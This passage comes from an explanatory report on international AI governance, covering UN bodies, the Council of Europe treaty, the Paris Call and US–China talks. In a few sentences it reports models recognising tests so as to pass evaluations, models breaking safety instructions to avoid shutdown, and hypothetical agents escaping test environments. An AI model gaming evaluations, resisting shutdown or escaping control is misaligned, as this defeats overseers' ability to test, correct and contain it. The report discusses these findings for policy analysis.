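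The experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and thought that anything from slow to extremely rapid progress was possible. This leaves governments with what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is clear, they may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to prevent harm.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. By then, several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report found that models had become better at telling a test from real use. This is a problem for the safety institutes, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass without being safe.

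AI changes so quickly that a yearly report is partly out of date when it appears. Bengio's team has tried to address this with shorter updates, such as one in October 2025 on models that reason step by step before they answer. Governments still have to rely on more recent tests to learn what the newest models can do.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, partly because the choice between acting early and waiting depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept, which scientific evidence alone cannot settle. China, the EU and the United States also have very different AI policies and would be unlikely to support a report that recommended the same policy to all of them. The drawback is that ministers can praise the report without acting on it.

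Around 30 countries, including the United States and China, supported the first edition of the scientific report. The United States withheld its support from the second, while China, the United Kingdom and the EU were among those that continued to back it. A government that supports the report helps to guide the process and welcomes the result, but does not necessarily accept every finding or promise to act on it. The loss of American support was therefore mostly symbolic, but it weakens the claim that the main AI powers are working from the same evidence.

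### What lasts when hosts and governments change

The American institute survived a change of government that could easily have ended it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given AI duties to its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). But his administration, like its predecessor, wanted to know what advanced models could do, especially where national security was involved, so it kept the testers and changed their mission. Technical work seems easiest to keep when governments with different politics find it useful.

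The Safety Report has lasted because it does not need unanimous approval, so one government can leave without stopping publication. Most of its money and staff have come from Britain, so a British government that lost interest could harm it more than the Americans did.

The company commitments depended more on the summits. Their only fixed deadline was the Paris meeting, and no later host was responsible for checking on them. The frameworks have lasted mainly because of legislation. California now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models must supply a framework to the AI Office.

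These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its framework, but they do not restore the promise to stop. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation in California is still legally unclear. Companies also have a reason to promise less if they can be fined for breaking their promises. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so it can revise the Responsible Scaling Policy, as it did most recently in July 2026, without changing what it has told regulators.

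## The United Nations process

The Bletchley Park summit left out 165 of the 193 members of the United Nations. All 193 have a vote in the General Assembly, but their agreements on AI have imposed few obligations. The main practical results so far are the Scientific Panel, which assesses the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern it.

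### The first UN texts

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence came first. The agency's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, took no part. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

The Recommendation has ten principles, many of them close to the OECD's, but it goes further into policy, with 11 policy areas that include gender, culture and the environment. Under the Recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not leave life and death decisions to machines. Governments with large surveillance programmes also accepted this wording, probably because a recommendation does not bind them.

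UNESCO's constitution does require members to submit a new recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and report on what they have done about it. A government that considers the text, rejects most of it and reports this has met this requirement. UNESCO also offers a readiness assessment that helps governments find gaps in their laws, skills and infrastructure, which may be more useful to a small ministry than the principles.

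The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The US-led resolution of 21 March promotes safe and trustworthy AI for development. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, but each state decides which systems those are. The Chinese-led resolution of 1 July covers capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries with infrastructure, skills and research. Such resolutions are only recommendations to governments, though they can direct the UN's own staff and create new UN bodies.

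*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the American resolution as part of a period when the United States embraced international institutions for governing AI. China's position at the UN has changed much less.

Guterres had meanwhile asked an advisory body of experts what the UN should do. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and is best known for its count of 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives. It proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund for capacity-building, a framework for data, and a small AI office. Guterres supported all the recommendations in a United Nations press release. The report did not propose an agency to inspect or punish companies, and its recommendations were not binding.

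### The Compact and resolution 79/325

The panel and the dialogue moved fastest because diplomats were already negotiating them. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement that also covers internet access, data and online safety. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, Guterres called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". That description is defensible because the United States was not part of the agreement UNESCO's members had reached three years earlier.

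The Compact contains political promises, and its clearest decision on AI was to create the two bodies. It left their design to later talks led by Spain and Costa Rica. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

| Text | Date | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | Members must consider it and report to UNESCO; they need not follow it |
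| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (led by the United States) | 21 March 2024 | Nothing; it encourages safe and trustworthy AI |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311 (led by China) | 1 July 2024 | Nothing; it encourages help for developing countries |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | September 2024 | Nothing; it is advice from experts |
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | No legal duties for states; they decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue |
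| General Assembly resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | The UN must run both bodies, and Panel candidates must disclose conflicts of interest; states need not attend, pay or act on the results |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325, provides no new budget for the staff who support the two bodies. The Secretary-General has to find these staff "within existing resources". The resolution also encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose publicly.

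The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI, a restriction that became tighter during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) stated only that the resolution itself "focuses on" the non-military domain. By 17 July, the next draft also confined the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and the final text kept this wording.

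Military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are hard to separate. The Panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons and treats malicious uses of chemical and biological technology as outside the mandate where they concern the military. The Panel could examine a model that helped a criminal make a nerve agent, but not an army laboratory's use of the same model for the same purpose, although much of the evidence about the model would be identical.

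### How experts join the Panel

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The appointment process works like this:

1. The Secretary-General publishes the criteria and an open call for candidates. Governments can nominate people, and the Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration".
2. Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Those who join have to keep their disclosures up to date.
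3. The Secretary-General recommends a list of 40, balanced by region, gender and field. No more than two people may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve.
4. The General Assembly appoints the members.

There were more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from African countries. Twenty-one are from OECD countries, which make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, so richer countries are still overrepresented.

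The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who also chairs the Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### The vote and the American objections

The United States asked for a vote on the list, which the Assembly might otherwise have approved without one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that on 12 February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

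The American representative described the Panel and the Dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also argued that because AI will determine economic and strategic competition this century, the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" it.

The Panel cannot regulate anything, and its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, so the argument about regulation does not fit it very well. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what could follow, since shared evidence is often the first step towards shared rules, as it was with climate change.

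The timing is also odd, because the United States let the Assembly create both bodies without a vote in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States requested a vote at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, so it could easily have requested one on this resolution too. Either the American position hardened over the following six months or the government had not considered the resolution worth opposing.

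Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative cited the expert's links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and a possible conflict of interest. States voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one person and accept the other 39.

China asked the Panel's new members to make capacity-building a "core issue", and Iran wanted them to hear developing countries. The United Kingdom asked them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, which was useful because the resolution has no rules for either.

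### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's central warning, as worded on its web page, is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with AI's growing capabilities.

The full report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that developers mostly design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Like the Safety Report, it warns that some models can recognise when they are being tested. In laboratory settings, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel contrasts AI testing with that of medicines and aircraft, which are routinely tested by independent bodies, and concludes that assurance about AI depends largely on developers'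 goodwill.

The report also has figures on who builds AI:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Private companies produced 91% of the notable models. Decisions about safeguards and release therefore sit mostly inside a few firms in two countries.

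The Panel argues that for other countries, access to AI matters less than the capacity to influence it. A health ministry that rents a foreign chatbot has access, but it may be unable to test the chatbot in local languages, adapt it to local clinics or keep it running if the supplier withdraws. AI development covers only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure to be meaningfully included.

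In India, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening prevented blindness because clinics could treat the patients it identified. Studies disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel takes this as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome, but differences in the studies' methods and the workers they covered could also explain some of the gap.

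The report covers only existing research and notes large gaps, including on whether rules for AI work. The members broadly agreed on the contents, but none had to endorse every point. Some figures are already out of date. The report says the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, but by November the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

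The Co-Chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The report still comes close when it says that investment in neglected languages and cultures is needed and that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help". A panel that describes problems in enough detail will often make some policies look better than others, whatever its mandate.

The next annual report is due in time for the May 2027 Dialogue. The Panel has also begun publishing shorter thematic briefs, including one on an incident in 2026.

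### Whether the Panel can stay independent

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Tony Oweke argues that governments take scientific advice more seriously if they helped shape it, but the more they shape it, the less reason anyone has to trust the science. He compares the Panel with the UN-backed bodies on climate change (IPCC) and biodiversity (IPBES), which give governments a formal role.

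| | Scientific Panel on AI | IPCC and IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a main assessment | One year | Six to seven years for the IPCC, about three for IPBES |
| Governments' part in the text | None; the Co-Chairs hear states' views up to twice a year | They help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries |
| Who sets the working rules | The resolution does not specify | A plenary of all member states |

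In the negotiations, developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the Panel, and more say over nominations. Wealthier countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, has inside knowledge of the talks but is not a neutral observer of this dispute.

The first report is modest evidence for the wealthier countries' position. It warns that the concentration of AI could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Governments as different as China, Iran and the United States would probably have argued for weeks over that sentence if they had needed to approve it. The disadvantage is that no government has accepted the findings as its own, so any government can ignore them.

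States can also decide, through the Assembly, whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue when they review the Compact in September 2027, although the Panel members' terms run until February 2029. Experts who want the Panel to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending too many governments before the review. Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that they have held back, but the pressure will be greater for the May 2027 report.

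Industry could also put pressure on the Panel. Governments agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States. Excluding them all would have kept people who know how the most advanced models work off the Panel.

In September 2026 the British news site Byline Times reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the Panel assesses (Ahmed, 2026). According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

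Resolution 79/325 requires experts to disclose conflicts of interest but does not bar people who have them, so this acknowledgement is less serious than it may sound. A tie to a funder also does not prove that a finding is biased, and the report's criticism of company testing is unlikely to please developers. The disclosure rule is weak because the resolution requires the UN to publish donations but does not clearly require it to publish members' disclosures. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether a conflict matters. The UN could fix this at little expense by publishing the disclosures.

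### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and lasted two days. Every UN member could attend, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures, with over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The EEAS may have counted differently, since two other UN meetings on technology took place in Geneva that week.

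Even the lower figure is nearly six times the number of countries at Bletchley Park. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a minister, and she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

The Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors to the UN from El Salvador and Estonia. They had consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tabassi and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

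The resolution fixed most of the format. After the opening, the Panel presented its report, then ministers and other participants gave statements. Four thematic sessions followed, on AI's opportunities and wider effects, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the sessions on opportunities and the divide at the same time, so a one-person delegation, which is common for small states, had to choose between them.

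At the opening, Guterres made his own proposals, including a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate. Governments did not have to respond, because the meeting did not negotiate a text.

A closing session called the "Dialogue of Dialogues" was about how to connect the many existing forums. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes Costa Rica's modest suggestion that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A company could then reuse the same paperwork in several countries. Chatham House accepts that this could not constrain the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful to everyone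 else.

### What the Co-Chairs recorded

The Dialogue's official result is a summary that the Co-Chairs published in September 2026. They wrote it themselves, and states did not vote on it or sign it. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI can do much for development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
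- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

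Few, if any, governments would publicly disagree with the first three points. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because it makes the UN a host but gives it no authority over other forums. None of the four areas mentions testing frontier AI or keeping it under human control, although the Panel had just warned about both.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), by Joris de Mooij of New York University, quotes the Co-Chairs' finding that states' views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". These are most of the questions a binding agreement would have to settle.

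At a side event in Geneva that the Global Network Initiative helped to run, discussion groups concluded that UN forums had created places for exchange but had not shown how outside contributions affect the outcome. For example, those who sent in the 1,500 submissions can compare them with the summary, but they cannot see why the Co-Chairs kept some ideas and dropped others.

### New York, May 2027

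The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026.

Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who only had to summarise what people said. The new pair must also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The result will feed into the review of the Compact that September.

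The resolution does not define "common understanding", but the understanding will have no legal force. It could be a list of shared priorities, such as child safety or incident reporting, or something as specific as Costa Rica's proposal. Governments have to agree on the text, so a state that dislikes a sentence can hold it up, which was impossible in Geneva. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, could object, or it could stay away and leave the others with a text it does not support.

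The usual complaint about such negotiations is that they produce wording so weak that nobody has a reason to refuse it. The record gives this complaint some support. The Compact and the three General Assembly resolutions in the table above all passed without a vote, and none specifies any action for governments or companies to take on frontier AI.

States could reserve consensus for the few questions that need it. The Panel can publish findings without their approval, and smaller groups can use the Dialogue to start projects that others may join later. Chatham House recommends such coalitions for pooling computing power or agreeing on how to detect deepfakes.

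The other common complaint is that the process is slow. AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* traces the advisory body, which recommended both the Panel and the Dialogue, to a 2020 UN roadmap. The Compact followed in 2024, the resolution 11 months later, the appointments almost six months after that, and the first report in July 2026, by which time developers had released several generations of models.

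Most of the delay came from governments deciding what to create. The Panel then produced its report within four months of its first meeting, which is very fast by IPCC standards. The UN can therefore produce evidence fairly quickly, but it is weak at turning that evidence into commitments, and a faster Panel does not help with that.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

Guterres has tried to speed up the political side. On 16 September 2026, after several people in the industry called for a pause in AI development, he argued that isolated, unverifiable and uneven voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

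He went further on 23 November at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Countries would also share information about serious incidents and near misses. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

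The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the Panel and the Dialogue were the means to achieve this. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes a plan for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. He also wanted to hold companies to account, as governments do in aviation and medicine. This goes far beyond the common ground the Co-Chairs had recorded two months earlier.

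The response in Bridgetown was friendly but had a different emphasis. As in the submissions to the Dialogue, governments supported safety and also asked for AI capacity. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries without their own data centres a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

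The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts the UN chief's call with an agreement that President Trump had reached with technology executives in September, which focused mainly on self-regulation. Independent oversight of frontier AI would achieve little without access to American companies, and the American government had voted against even a panel that only writes reports. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

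Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to pursue the idea. Only member states can negotiate a framework that a Secretary-General proposes. The closest they have to a negotiation is the consultation that Williams and Cha must hold before September 2027. Its mandate is to find common understandings on priorities, not to write rules or create an oversight body.

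## The Council of Europe treaty, the Paris Call and the US–China talks

A government that does not want to wait for all 193 UN members can look for a few partners instead. The usual argument, which Kerry and colleagues partly share, is that a smaller group can agree on more, not least because fewer members can delay a text. Three recent cases help test this argument: a treaty from the Council of Europe, a declaration that a few governments and AI companies signed in Paris, and talks between the United States and China.

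### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a copy of the official announcement on the website of CAIDP, a policy group. All 46 member states helped draft it, along with the EU and 11 other states, including Argentina, Japan and the United States.

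As a framework convention, it sets results that each party must achieve and lets the party choose the laws that will achieve them. In the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, parties have these main duties:

- Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and stop it from undermining elections, courts and other democratic institutions.
- Apply general principles, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.
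- Document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and make sure that people have enough information to contest decisions based on them.
- Give those people an effective way to complain to an authority.
- Assess risks before and during use, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.
- Set up independent oversight, and report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining.

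If a city's welfare office used an AI system to decide whose benefits to investigate, the city would have to assess beforehand whether the system might single out one ethnic group, and keep checking once it was running. A woman who lost her benefits because of the system could find out enough about its role to challenge the decision, and an authority would have to consider her complaint.

The convention addresses many of the same issues as the OECD Principles, but it is stronger on explanations and adds a right to complain. It has no court of its own, and parties are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. The woman would have to rely on her country's authorities and courts, or on the older European Convention on Human Rights if her country belongs to it.

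### Companies, security services and armies

The convention applies in full only to public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party decides how to deal with the rest of the private sector. The convention also excludes several kinds of activity.

| Activity | How the convention applies |
|---|---|
| AI use by a public authority, or by a company acting for it | In full |
| AI use by any other company | The party chooses between applying the convention's principles and duties and taking "other appropriate measures" |
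| Protection of national security | The party may leave it out, but must still respect international law and democratic institutions |
| National defence | Outside the convention |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Outside the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

A party must declare how it will cover companies when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its approach later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to companies. Ukraine will take other, unspecified measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act and other relevant EU law.

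An insurer that used AI to reject customers would have to meet the convention's standards in Norway, while its obligations in Ukraine would depend on what the government decided to do. Ukraine must still address the risks from private companies, but "appropriate measures" could mean anything from a detailed statute to voluntary guidance.

This choice probably made the convention easier to accept for governments that disagree about regulating business. It also makes the treaty weaker on advanced AI, since private companies build nearly all frontier models. Under the research exemption, a developer could also train a dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory without the convention clearly applying.

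### Signatures without entry into force

Ten parties signed the Council of Europe treaty on the first day, 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Irish Tech News lists them as Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. By late October 2026, 21 parties had signed and only the EU had ratified.

| Group | Signed | Ratified |
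|---|---|---|
| European Union, on behalf of its 27 members | Yes | 15 May 2026 |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU (19) | 15 | 0 |
| States outside the Council of Europe | 5 (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay) | 0 |

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if four more signatories ratified in mid-December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

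The EU counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so unless one does, the three will have to come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Fifteen of these non-EU members have signed, which makes this achievable, but the first binding AI treaty is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature in Vilnius.

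The EU's ratification has also changed little in practice, since the EU already had its more detailed AI Act. The treaty would make more difference in a country without such a law. The United States is the most important signatory without one. It signed under President Biden, but the current administration has opposed international AI rules elsewhere.

States outside Europe that helped draft the convention can sign it now. Any other state, such as Brazil or India, must wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation, which every existing party must approve.

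### What the Paris Call promises

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much less formal than the Council of Europe treaty and was agreed much faster. The signatories agreed the text on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Call is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025.

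Six countries signed the Call on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs and Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open to new supporters. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, for unclear reasons.

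The wording was also changing. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not contain the word.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a government institute test its models for a few days before release could probably keep the testing promise without changing anything.

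In another, stricter-sounding passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation. A developer in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them, which might include red-teaming methods and stress test results. This could be one of the more useful promises, because outsiders have struggled to compare companies' reports under the Hiroshima process.

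The commitment on incident alerts is looser. Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents consistently and quickly sharing information about serious cyber incidents and loss of control over AI systems. They will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If an AI agent escaped from a signatory's test environment, the Call would encourage the company to warn governments and other developers, but it does not set a deadline or specify whom to contact. Governments make a firmer commitment to whistleblowers, who are to have confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

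Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers a stage of development that the Council of Europe convention largely leaves out. However, developers do not commit to when they would use these mechanisms.

### Who stayed away, and the dispute over its force

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did join the discussion. Amazon, xAI and all the Chinese developers are also missing from the published lists. The Call covers Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, but the US government, which has the most power over them, is not part of it.

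The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk, and the text also contains no deadlines, no penalties and no body to check on the signatories. The Call refers to the Seoul commitments of 2024 as groundwork, but it lacks their deadline and their promise to hold back models with intolerable risks.

Macron presented the result more favourably, saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and responsibility for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* likewise reports that participants backed these aims. But some participants did not sign, and the qualifications in the text make the testing promise weaker than he described.

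A better defence is that the signatories described the Call as a foundation for further work, and that it brings developers and governments together in one text. Safety groups were divided over it. SaferAI, whose audit had strongly criticised companies' safety frameworks, signed, as did LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation. Both would have known that the Call was not a regulation, and presumably thought that a weak commitment could lead to a stronger one. That will depend on the common evaluation framework, which the signatories have promised but not yet written.

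### The US–China dialogue

China has joined neither the convention nor the Call, and US participation in either is doubtful at best. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

An incident channel between the United States and China could be valuable even if they agree on nothing else. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and started to disrupt hospital computers in China, Chinese officials would have to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and share technical details that would help to stop the agent. Chinese officials would still have to believe them, but they would be more likely to do so if the warning came before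 the damage.

The existence of an AI channel is also weak evidence that the US and Chinese governments would use it in a crisis, when they would need it most. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Most of what is publicly known comes from what each side said afterwards:

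- Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.
- China's account of the talks said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

The first two statements come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports Bessent's statement and notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

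The missing text matters because the three statements differ. Keeping AI under human control could be a broad aim for civilian technology, a rule for weapons, or both. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only switches on a system that then chooses its own targets. Without agreed wording, each government can later say it meant the weaker version.

The United States and China have put a narrower promise in writing before. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments' written accounts included the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was not legally binding either, but each government could cite the other's account.

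### Whether smaller groups agreed on more

The evidence gives only limited support to the claim that smaller groups agree on more. If group size were the main factor, the United States and China, as the smallest group, should have agreed on the most, but they have produced the least public text of the three. Their talks did allow the two countries that matter most for AI accidents and military decisions to discuss both subjects, which the UN's civilian forums cannot offer. However, the talks gave no role to other states that might suffer from an accident or a war between the two.

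Of these forums, the Council of Europe went furthest toward binding law, and more than 50 states took part in the drafting. This was possible partly because its members already shared a human rights court and decades of experience with treaties. But even without China and most of the developing world, the drafters disagreed about private companies and national security. To keep every state's support, they let each one choose how to apply the treaty to companies and included a security exemption. Most signatories have yet to ratify the treaty.

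The Paris Call shows more clearly what a small group can gain. Its signatories dealt directly with loss of control, shutdown and internal use of models, subjects that had disappeared from the 90-country New Delhi declaration. Developers, who can test and shut down models themselves, also took part. The drawback was that the American and Chinese governments and several of the largest companies did not join.

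In September 2026, only weeks before the Paris Call, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call has fewer countries and softer terms, probably because the companies in Paris were accepting promises about their own conduct, while the September leaders were calling for rules that would apply mainly to others.

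The strongest evidence for working in small groups is the EU's AI Act, which falls outside these three cases. The EU's 27 members agreed to binding duties and fines, which no wider group has matched. They did so through a parliament, a court and voting rules that let a majority overrule a reluctant government. Few other groups have similar institutions, so reducing membership is unlikely to produce the same result elsewhere. Shared institutions and a willingness to make sacrifices seem to matter more than the number of members.

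## The China-led World AI Cooperation Organization

China has stayed outside most of the Western-led forums, though it accepted the declarations from Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, which other governments had drafted. Since 2023 it has also proposed its own texts, which led to the founding of WAICO in July 2026.

### From an initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, in 2023. The next year China led the UN General Assembly resolution on capacity-building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Guangming Daily.

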